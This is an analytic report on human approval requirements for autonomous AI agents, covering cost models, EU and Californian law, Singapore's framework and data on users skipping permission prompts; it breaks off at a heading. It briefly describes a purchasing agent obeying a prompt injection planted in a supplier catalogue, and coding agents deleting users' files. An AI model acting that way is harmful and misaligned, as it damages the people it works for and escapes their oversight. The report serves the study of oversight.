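# Human approval requirements and the adoption of autonomous AI agents

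## What an approval requirement is and how it can affect adoption

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that can answer questions and also take actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or paying a bill. An approval requirement is a rule that a person must approve such an action before it takes effect. These requirements appear in some laws, company procedures and software products. Their effect on the adoption of agents is not obvious. Approval takes time, which should slow adoption. But many organisations would not let an agent handle their money without a person's final approval, so a requirement might make them willing to use one.

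Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that monitors an email inbox for supplier invoices, extracts the amounts, identifies the suppliers, suggests the accounts to charge and drafts purchase invoices. A person must approve each draft before it becomes a purchase invoice, and must also approve any new supplier before the agent adds it to the records.

Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, offers an agent that can turn an emailed invoice into a bill if the bill passes the customer's policy checks. The bill then goes through whatever approval steps the customer has set up. For eligible invoices, the system next creates a virtual card for the exact amount, enters the card details in the supplier's payment portal on the due date and matches the transaction to the bill. Ramp advises customers to let low-value, low-risk invoices be approved automatically, and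 a customer that took this advice could have an invoice received and paid without anyone looking at it.

### Sign-off and other kinds of oversight

The AI company Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. That definition would include a chatbot that looks up a single web page. Hard questions about approval arise with a narrower group, autonomous agents, which carry out tasks of several steps by acting on other systems, for example by running commands, sending messages or making payments. Because these tasks have several steps, a person could approve every step or only the payment.

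Sign-off means approving a particular action or decision. It is one part of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. A system has a human in the loop when it cannot complete an action until a person has taken part.

Monitoring with the power to interrupt differs from an approval requirement because the agent goes ahead when the person is away instead of waiting for sign-off. People do trade approval for monitoring. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, let it act without approval more often than new users did, and also interrupted it more often.

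Review can also come after the agent acts. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the user inspects the changes later. This is sensible when changes are easy to undo, but less so when mistakes repeat. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's catalogue page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at a fifth above the market price before the monthly review.

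Published scales of autonomy differ on how much an agent does by itself when a person has to approve its actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers for agents in finance. In the middle tier, a person approves every material action after seeing the specific resource it will affect. In the top tier, nobody approves actions, and software blocks those outside set limits. If the agent cannot continue, the system falls back to a safe state as far as possible, and a person is told afterwards. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also uses five levels, but it places the user as "approver" at the fourth, just below the "observer", who has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or reaches a consequential action.

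Approval requirements differ in how much the person can change. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish a human who can only stop the process or let it proceed from one whose answer shapes the result. They call the first arrangement "trivial monitoring". A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject is an example. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice shapes the result. Much sign-off on agents only lets the person accept or reject.

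### Who sets the requirement, and what counts as adoption

Who can remove an approval requirement depends on who imposed it. A legal requirement binds an organisation however burdensome it is. As an example, the textbook says that decisions with legal effect on a person under the EU's data protection law must always go to human review. Governments also issue guidance with less force. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* announces a framework under which organisations define significant checkpoints that require human approval. IMDA, the Singaporean agency behind the framework, gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples, and leaves organisations to decide where the checkpoints go.

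Company policy is easier to change because the firm that wrote it can rewrite it. Ramp's customers, for instance, configure their own approval steps.

Product defaults are the weakest kind of requirement and probably the most widespread, since many people never change their settings. They can also change suddenly. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product by default asked users to approve every file change and shell command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that in August 2026 Anthropic began starting new sessions on most of its subscription plans in a mode where an automated check reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions start interactive sessions this way on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy rules. A company can still turn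 the automated mode off for all its staff.

Adoption also has two parts. Breadth is how many organisations or people use agents, and autonomy is how much the agents may do without asking. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step.

An approval requirement can push breadth and autonomy in opposite directions. In a hypothetical industry of twelve firms, two let agents pay invoices unattended and ten refuse to use agents at all. A regulator then makes sign-off compulsory, which reassures the ten enough to start using agents. Breadth has risen from two firms to twelve, but no agent now pays invoices without asking, so a report that only said "adoption rose" would leave out the loss of autonomy.

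An agent's stated autonomy may also differ from its autonomy in practice. According to Hsu and colleagues, a firm's claim that its agent works at a given tier does not hold if the approval logs show that people approve requests reflexively. An agent whose requests are always approved is, in practice, acting alone.

### A simple decision model

A little arithmetic shows when approval helps an agent into use and when it keeps one out. Let *V* be what the firm gains from each action the agent takes, *q* the chance that the action does harm, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *C* be the cost of having a person review the action, and *d* the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. A firm that bears all the losses, and cares only about averages, will use the agent without approval if

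*V* > *qL*

and with approval if

*V* > *C* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L*.

The last term is the expected loss from the harmful actions the reviewer misses. In this model, reviewers never block a good action, and one error does not lead to another. The numbers that follow are invented.

An approval requirement can make an agent worth adopting. For example, an agent that pays invoices might save a firm $2 per payment but get one payment in a hundred wrong, at a cost of $500 per error. Without review, the expected loss from errors is $5 per payment, which exceeds the $2 saved, so the firm won't use the agent. If a reviewer who costs $0.50 per payment stops 80% of the wrong payments, the expected loss falls to $1. The total cost is then $1.50 per payment, and the firm comes out $0.50 ahead.

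Suppose another agent files receipts. Each filing saves $0.30, but only one in ten thousand goes wrong, again at a cost of $500. The expected loss is $0.05 per filing, so the firm lets the agent work without approval. If a rule requires approval, the review alone costs more than the filing saves, and the firm stops using the agent.

A compulsory approval rule can also make an agent less profitable and take away its autonomy without stopping the firm from using it. If the invoice agent were as reliable as the filing agent, the firm would clear $1.95 per payment without approval and $1.49 with it. Under the rule, it would earn $0.46 less per payment but still profit from using the agent.

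For a firm that bears all its losses and knows how good its reviewers are, a law requiring approval can slow adoption or leave it unchanged, but cannot speed it. In the invoice example, such a firm would hire the reviewer without a law, because $0.50 is better than nothing. Where review isn't profitable, requiring it either costs the firm money or leads it to give up the agent.

So if legal requirements do speed adoption, one of the assumptions must be false. The firm may not bear the whole loss, it may misjudge its reviewers, or it may depend on outsiders who cannot tell whether it reviews anything. Hsu and colleagues argue that regulators, customers and other outsiders lack a common way to assess agents in finance, and that trust and adoption therefore lag behind what the technology can do. A rule that binds every firm might reassure these outsiders when a single firm's promise would not.

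*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contains a close relative of this model. There the firm chooses *a*, the share of actions that go ahead without review, to minimise its cost per action:

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *c* is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* measures how far errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the firm should review every action when *h* is greater than *c* and none otherwise. But if *h* is 80% of *c* and *β* is 1.5, the firm should review about 92% of actions rather than none. The forty bad orders are an example of the spread that *β* measures.

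The textbook's model is limited in what it can show about adoption because it assumes that reviewers catch every error and that the agent runs in every case. Under the second assumption, an approval requirement can never stop a deployment. According to the textbook, nobody has estimated its model's parameters, and the numbers in the model above are invented. Both models are useful for seeing how their variables depend on one another.

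### Three accounts of what sign-off does

One account treats sign-off as a **safety measure**, which means that *d* is high. For the invoice agent, *d* must be above 0.7, because a reviewer who stops fewer than 70% of bad payments leaves the firm losing money. If this account is right, reviewers in experiments should catch most of the harmful actions that researchers plant, and firms that add sign-off should see total losses per action fall. Firms should also drop sign-off once *qdL* no longer exceeds *C*, which for the invoice agent happens when errors become rarer than one in 800. A firm that keeps paying reviewers well past that point, with no law requiring it, probably has a reason other than safety.

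There is reason to doubt that *d* is high. Mitchell and colleagues stress that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. An agent's user has to check a long, fast stream of actions while pursuing their own goal, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong.

On the **liability shield** account, approval changes who bears the loss. If *s* is the share of the remaining loss that the firm still bears once a person has approved the action, the firm goes ahead when *V* > *C* + *sq*(1 − *d*)*L*. Suppose the reviewer of invoices catches nothing, but approval leaves the firm with only a fifth of each loss. The other $4 of expected loss per payment falls on somebody else, perhaps the supplier or an insurer. The firm's cost is $0.50 for the review plus $1 of expected loss, or $1.50. This is the same as when the reviewer was good, so the firm's accounts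 alone would not show whether approval prevents losses or shifts them to others.

Approval can shift blame as well as financial liability. Chiodo and colleagues warn that putting a human in the loop can protect the system, because the human takes the blame and a faulty system stays in use. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for that person, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If they are right, we would expect firms to keep sign-off even after learning that it catches few errors, and to adopt agents faster where approval actually reduces what they owe. If courts leave the whole loss with the firm regardless of approval, the expected protection can influence only firms that misunderstand the law.

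In the remaining account, approval is an **enabler of riskier deployment** because the firm believes *d* is higher than it is. Suppose the firm believes that its reviewers stop 80% of bad payments when they stop only 20%. It expects a cost of $1.50 per payment but incurs $4.50, which leaves a net loss of $2.50 per payment on an agent it would not have used without approval. The world is also worse off than if approval had not been available, because the firm would then not have used the agent and none of the bad payments would have happened. If this account is right, people should become more willing to use an agent, and to use it for riskier tasks, once someone can approve its actions, whether or not the approval catches anything.

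Under all three accounts, some firms will adopt agents with sign-off that they would have refused without it, so a rise in adoption is not evidence for one account over the others. A better test is to show a firm its reviewers' true catch rate. If the rate is low, a firm that had overestimated it should use agents less, whereas a firm that wanted sign-off as a shield has no reason to.

The accounts can also be true of the same firm at different times. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approval from turning into "meaningless rubber stamping", and Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop paying close attention. A firm might test its reviewers in the first week, correctly find that they stop 80% of bad payments, and still rely on that figure a year later, when they stop only 20%.

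## What the law requires of the human

Few laws require a person to approve each action an AI agent takes. The European Union's AI Act mostly requires that a person be able to step in. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. The Act divides those duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work.

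### Article 14: being able to oversee

The Act's oversight rules are in the five paragraphs of *Article 14*, whose current text the European Commission publishes online. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so oversight is partly a backstop.

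Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider of a recruitment agent might build in a control that holds all outgoing rejections, and also tell employers to check a sample of them every day.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

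- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

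The duty on automation bias is weak. A provider could plausibly meet it with a warning in the training material. The article doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers still accept wrong outputs after reading the warning, although researchers have measured this in experiments.

Only paragraph 5 requires sign-off. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not bind police and border agencies, which are some of the most obvious users of the technology.

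The legislators wrote an approval requirement into paragraph 5, so they could have written one into the rest of Article 14, but they did not. Article 14 alone would therefore allow a recruitment agent to reject applicants overnight without approval, provided that a recruiter could monitor it, stop it and reverse its rejections in the morning.

This reading has a limit, because some actions can't be reversed. If an agent that ranks emergency calls sends the only ambulance to the wrong address, an override twenty minutes later is useless. For such systems, approval before the action may be the only practical way to give the overseer the power that paragraph 4 describes. When the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, it still planned separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Those could settle when approval is necessary.

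Sign-off on each decision can cost much more than oversight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the recruitment agent screens 10,000 applications a month and one overseer works 160 hours a month at $50 an hour. Oversight then costs $0.80 per application. If a recruiter must instead spend three minutes approving each decision, the cost is $2.50 per application. At 100,000 applications a month, the same overseer costs $0.08 per application, while sign-off still costs $2.50 and takes about thirty full-time recruiters. The overseer would then have less than six seconds per application. A regulator might well decide that this isn't effective oversight, but the Act sets no ratio of people to decisions.

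### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers otherwise remain free to organise their own staff. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

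According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to assume that an organisational chart satisfies the duty to assign competent people. But a name on a chart is no evidence that the person knows how the agent fails or has the authority to switch it off. The logs may be better evidence because, if they record approvals, an inspector could see whether an overseer ever disagreed with the agent. Hsu and colleagues would test a firm's claims about its agents in the same way.

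Article 26 can create approval requirements indirectly, because it obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. Article 14 lets the provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If the instructions for a welfare agent require a caseworker to approve every refusal, a public authority that skips this step breaks the law. How much human approval the Act leads to will therefore depend a good deal on providers. A cautious provider might require approval in its instructions to protect itself, while a competitor might advertise that its agent needs less.

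### When the duties begin, and which agents they cover

None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main reasons it gives are the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to that month.

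Article 14's duties have not yet begun, so any effect on adoption so far comes from firms preparing for them. Firms also have a small reason to launch early, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, so the exemption may not last long if authorities treat a new model as a significant change.

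The 2026 regulation mentions agents once in its lists, as "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in a set of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code adds no oversight duty. Whether a stand-alone agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The Act lists the relevant uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive.

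Under the AI Act, an agent that ranks job applicants or scores a person's creditworthiness would normally be high-risk. An agent that assesses only the creditworthiness of companies would not. On a plain reading of the Act's list of high-risk uses, Microsoft's agent for supplier invoices would not be high-risk either, even though a mistake could cost a firm a lot of money. Coding agents are generally not high-risk unless their provider intends them for a listed use. Much of the current market for agents is in work outside the list, where the Act leaves approval to companies and product defaults.

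General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Terms of service that ban screening job applicants would not help a provider whose advertising shows the agent doing it. An office assistant marketed for almost any task could therefore be high-risk while a specialised invoice agent is not.

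These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 and that the final version is due by the end of the year.

### Where human involvement brings lighter rules

European law also gives firms reasons to involve a person voluntarily, because human involvement can take a system outside the scope of stricter rules. If a token reviewer were enough, a firm could qualify for lighter regulation by having someone click "approve", whether or not that person caught any errors. Ben Green raises a related worry in his survey of 41 oversight policies.

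**Automated decisions under the GDPR.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. According to the National Law Review, its Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions that use personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, unless the person consents or another exception applies, such as necessity for a contract. Such decisions therefore don't always have to go to human review, contrary to the textbook's claim. A firm that relies on consent or a contract can automate the decision, but it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. This means a human may get involved only after someone complains.

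Unless an exception applies, a firm needs a person to take part in the decision itself. A recruitment agent that rejects applicants overnight might comply with Article 14 of the AI Act but still violate Article 22 of the GDPR.

The leading case on how much that person must do is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. On that view, nobody would have made an automated decision, because the agency made no decision and the lender's decision wasn't automated.

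The Court rejected the argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and that this mattered more than the presence of people at the bank. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* notes that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

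A nominal reviewer at the bank therefore did not help SCHUFA. Under earlier guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must likewise be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. By analogy, a company that sells an agent for scoring job applicants could be making automated decisions itself if employers nearly always follow the scores.

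The test is hard to apply, though. A reviewer may agree with an agent 99% of the time because they aren't paying attention, or because the agent is right 99% of the time. The Court also gave no agreement rate below which a lender no longer draws strongly on a score. A firm that wants to show that its reviewers think for themselves would need better evidence than the agreement rate, such as how often they catch errors the firm has planted.

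According to the draft guidelines, human involvement has no direct effect on whether the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk, because it cannot change what the system is for. The European Commission adds that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a human to take part.

The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts systems for listed uses that pose no significant risk, including because they don't materially influence decisions. A system must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by school grade; it improves work that a person has already finished; it looks for patterns and deviations in past human decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review"; or it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the relevant legal provisions.

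Human involvement can help a provider show that a system's job is this limited. But a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case isn't doing preparatory work, even if a person makes the final decision. A welfare agent that retrieves the rules for a caseworker could be exempt, while one that drafts "refuse this claim" for the caseworker to sign could not use that exemption.

Only the condition on patterns and deviations mentions human review, which must be "proper". Under the draft guidelines, this means the review should be meaningful and comprehensive, and should consider what went into the original human assessment as well as the system's output. If software flags a teacher's grade as unusual, somebody must look again at the grounds for the grade before changing it, and clicking "accept" would not be enough.

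Two further rules make these exemptions hard for providers of agents to use. A system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. An agent that ranks job applicants will nearly always profile them. The Commission would also assess connected systems as a whole, including agentic ones whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider could not split a hiring agent into a document sorter, a summariser and a scheduler and claim an exemption for each.

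Providers assess for themselves whether an exemption applies, so they could judge in their own favor. They must document this assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database. Regulation 2026/1744 shortened the registration form but kept both duties, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

Human sign-off brings its clearest legal benefit in publishing. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. If an agent wrote and posted a listed company's sustainability report, the report would need a label unless the company's compliance staff had reviewed it and the company took editorial responsibility for it.

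In its final guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2026) describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval without real engagement does not count. In one of the Commission's examples, a website must label its articles because a second AI system edits them and a human editor only glances at the grammar.

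The exemption also stops applying if an AI system makes a substantive change after the review. A publishing agent that gets approval on Monday and updates the figures on Tuesday has to go back to the reviewer or add a label. The public should also be able to easily find the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, so that a publisher can't avoid the label by relying on an anonymous approver.

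Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a review took place, since a careful editor and a careless one can publish the same article. Publishers can sign up to a code of practice to help show that they comply. *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the Commission and the AI Board confirmed the code as adequate in July 2026. A publisher that wants to avoid the label still has an incentive to call a quick read a review.

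### A sign-off mandate and a voluntary framework

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, is a true approval requirement. It covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether treatment is necessary. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

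The physician must therefore make the decision, whereas Article 14 would require only that someone be able to override it. A physician who signed a denial without opening the file would not comply with the bill's wording, and batch approvals like those at issue in the Cigna litigation would be hard to reconcile with it. But the bill sets no minimum time per case, so a physician who skims each file for twenty seconds could claim to have considered it.

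The ban on software acting alone lists denials, delays and modifications, but not approvals. Insurers therefore seem free to let an agent approve treatment by itself and send everything else to a physician, although the sentence on who may determine medical necessity isn't limited to denials. If an agent could safely approve 850 of every 1,000 requests, physicians would need to review only the other 150. An insurer that would never have let software refuse care might adopt the agent on those terms. Because each request the agent approved would save the cost of a physician's review, the insurer would also have a reason to let it approve more.

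Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, is voluntary and lets organisations choose their own approval checkpoints. To address the problem of reviewers who approve requests without properly checking them, it recommends that organisations make the requests easy to understand, train the people who answer them and audit whether the oversight works. The framework sets no penalty for ignoring this advice, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

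A firm in Singapore could remove a human checkpoint once its audits showed that approvers were catching no errors, as long as no law required the checkpoint. But a California insurer must keep its physicians reviewing denials no matter how accurate the software becomes.

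## How approval slows agents and how users respond

An agent that needs approval has to stop and wait for a person to reply, whether the requirement comes from a law, a company or a product's settings. The total delay depends on how often this happens and how long each reply takes.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a task consists of *n* actions, each of which takes the agent *m* seconds. A share *p* of the actions need approval, and each request holds the agent up for *w* seconds. The whole task then takes

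*n*(*m* + *pw*)

seconds. With forty actions of five seconds each and no approvals, the agent finishes in 200 seconds. If a person must approve every action and takes twenty seconds each time, the task takes 1,000 seconds. If only one action in twenty needs approval, it takes 240.

The figures of five and twenty seconds are invented, but forty actions is realistic for a coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four user prompts, each leading to around ten actions on average. A prompt led to about five actions for novices and about twelve for experts, so requiring approval for every action would interrupt an expert's agent more than twice as often per prompt. Even Claude Code's old default was less strict, because it let the agent read files without asking.

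Approval also limits how much work one person can supervise. A reviewer who spends twenty seconds on each approval and never takes a break can give 1,440 in an eight-hour day, enough for 36 tasks that need forty approvals each or 720 tasks that need two. The 36 tasks take ten hours of agent time, so the reviewer can keep little more than one agent running. The 720 tasks take 48 hours, which is six agents running all day. The real numbers would be lower, because several agents will sometimes request approval at once and have to wait.

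As agents get faster, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the total time, *pw*/(*m* + *pw*). If a person approves every action and a new model cuts the agent's time per action from five seconds to one, the task shrinks only from 1,000 seconds to 840, and the share spent waiting rises from 80% to 95%. Even an infinitely fast agent would need 800 seconds. If the person approves only one action in twenty, the new model cuts the task from 240 seconds to 80. A firm that approves everything therefore has much less reason to pay for a faster agent than one that approves few actions.

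The formula uses twenty seconds for both the agent's wait and the reviewer's effort, but the two can differ a lot. If a request arrives just after a developer leaves for lunch, the agent might wait 45 minutes for an answer that takes five seconds to give. This matters most for long tasks that nobody watches. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. If it had needed approval for a command at 10:05, it would probably have done nothing more until morning.

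According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions now that it defaults to an automated check instead of asking the user. Tasks don't necessarily finish nine times sooner, because the agent was also working between the old interruptions.

Anthropic's staff have run into the limit on attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions to agents waiting for human input.

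The 80% figure covers more than waiting for approval, since an agent that has finished its work and needs a new instruction is also waiting for human input. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, adds that measuring idle time by the clock counts a person going home for the night as a bottleneck. It also isn't clear that idle agents matter much. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

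### What users do about the requests

Many users turn approval requests off. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for fairly new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's prompt and the agent's next stop.

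Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but both trends have other possible explanations. Every user started with approval prompts on by default, so auto-approve may have risen partly because people found the setting. People who disliked the product probably left before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

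Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. The 9% interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that monitoring provides the safety that approval was supposed to provide.

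Users also get around the prompts in other ways. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Some 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed certain commands, and many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent do nearly anything its user could do, so users may think they have kept the approval requirement when little of it is left.

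These users responded to approval prompts by giving the agent more autonomy, and kept using it. Anthropic says the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, when the agent still asked for approval by default. So the number of users can grow quickly under an approval requirement that they can switch off. Nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the requirement, since people who gave up on the agent because of the prompts soon drop out of the usage data.

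In an independent study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read approval requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approval cancels out the time an agent is supposed to save, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

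The respondents came from the researchers' contacts, social media and forums such as Reddit, so they may not be typical. They also had some reason to describe themselves favorably, and Salerno and colleagues think more than a third have probably become less careful.

Approval requests compete with other tasks for the user's attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that a developer using a coding agent has to judge both the code it writes and the actions it asks to take. The paper adds that little is known about whether people who review the code carefully also look closely at the actions.

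### What a 93% acceptance rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and argued that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex, which it attributes to approval fatigue.

The acceptance rate can't establish that by itself, because a careful reviewer will also accept nearly all requests if nearly all of them are harmless. As in the decision model, let *q* be the chance that an action does harm and *d* the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops. Let *f* be the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses anyway, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach. The acceptance rate is then

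1 − *qd* − (1 − *q*)*f*.

Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful and that users refuse 7% of the harmless ones. A reviewer who catches every harmful request accepts 92.9% of all requests, and one who catches none accepts 93.0%. Vigilance can never change the acceptance rate by more than the share of requests that are harmful, which here is a tenth of a percentage point. Ordinary differences in how often users refuse harmless requests would hide such a small change.

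The refusals suggest that at least some users read the prompts, because a person who always clicked "approve" would accept 100%. But the average may hide large differences between users. If three-quarters of the prompts went to people who accept everything and the rest to people who refuse 28%, the overall approval rate would still be 93%. The rise to 97% could come from tired users or from agents that propose fewer bad commands.

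Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users object when they have a reason to. However, a plan contains many choices a developer might reasonably want to change, while a command that runs a project's tests contains almost none. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the form of the request causes the inattention. Showing that would require presenting the same hazard both in a plan and in an individual permission request.

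Experiments that plant a harmful request and record who approves it give better evidence of approval fatigue than the 93% figure. In Anthropic's own experiment, most of the paid testers approved the harmful request. A third of respondents to a survey by Salerno and colleagues also said they had become less careful. But the same survey suggests that users still pay attention to some requests. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests.

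It makes sense for users to ration their attention like this. Suppose reading a request properly takes twenty seconds and clicking without reading takes two. If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who reads them all spends an extra five hours for each harmful request. That is worthwhile if the mistake would erase the customer database, but not if it would take ten minutes to undo.

### What goes wrong without a careful reviewer

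Some users have lost much of their work after skipping the check. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. They counted user review as a factor in 105 of the reports. Auto-approval was a factor in 80 and an uninformative prompt in 31, with some reports counted under both. In one case, a user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

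The 31 reports of uninformative prompts suggest that users need more than concentration to catch dangerous requests. A request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, so a user could read the request carefully and still approve something disastrous.

These counts are not accident rates. Zhong and colleagues drew their reports mainly from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and from forums and social media, and people don't usually post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. Also, 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Nor do the reports establish that auto-approval is no riskier than approval, even though it figures in 28% of them, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start with the checks bypassed. The reports cover thirteen different agent products, and people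 may be readier to publicise some mishaps than others. The reports do show that the failures happen, how they happen, and that some can't be undone. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harmful or exploitable cases involved damage that was at least partly permanent.

### Asking less often

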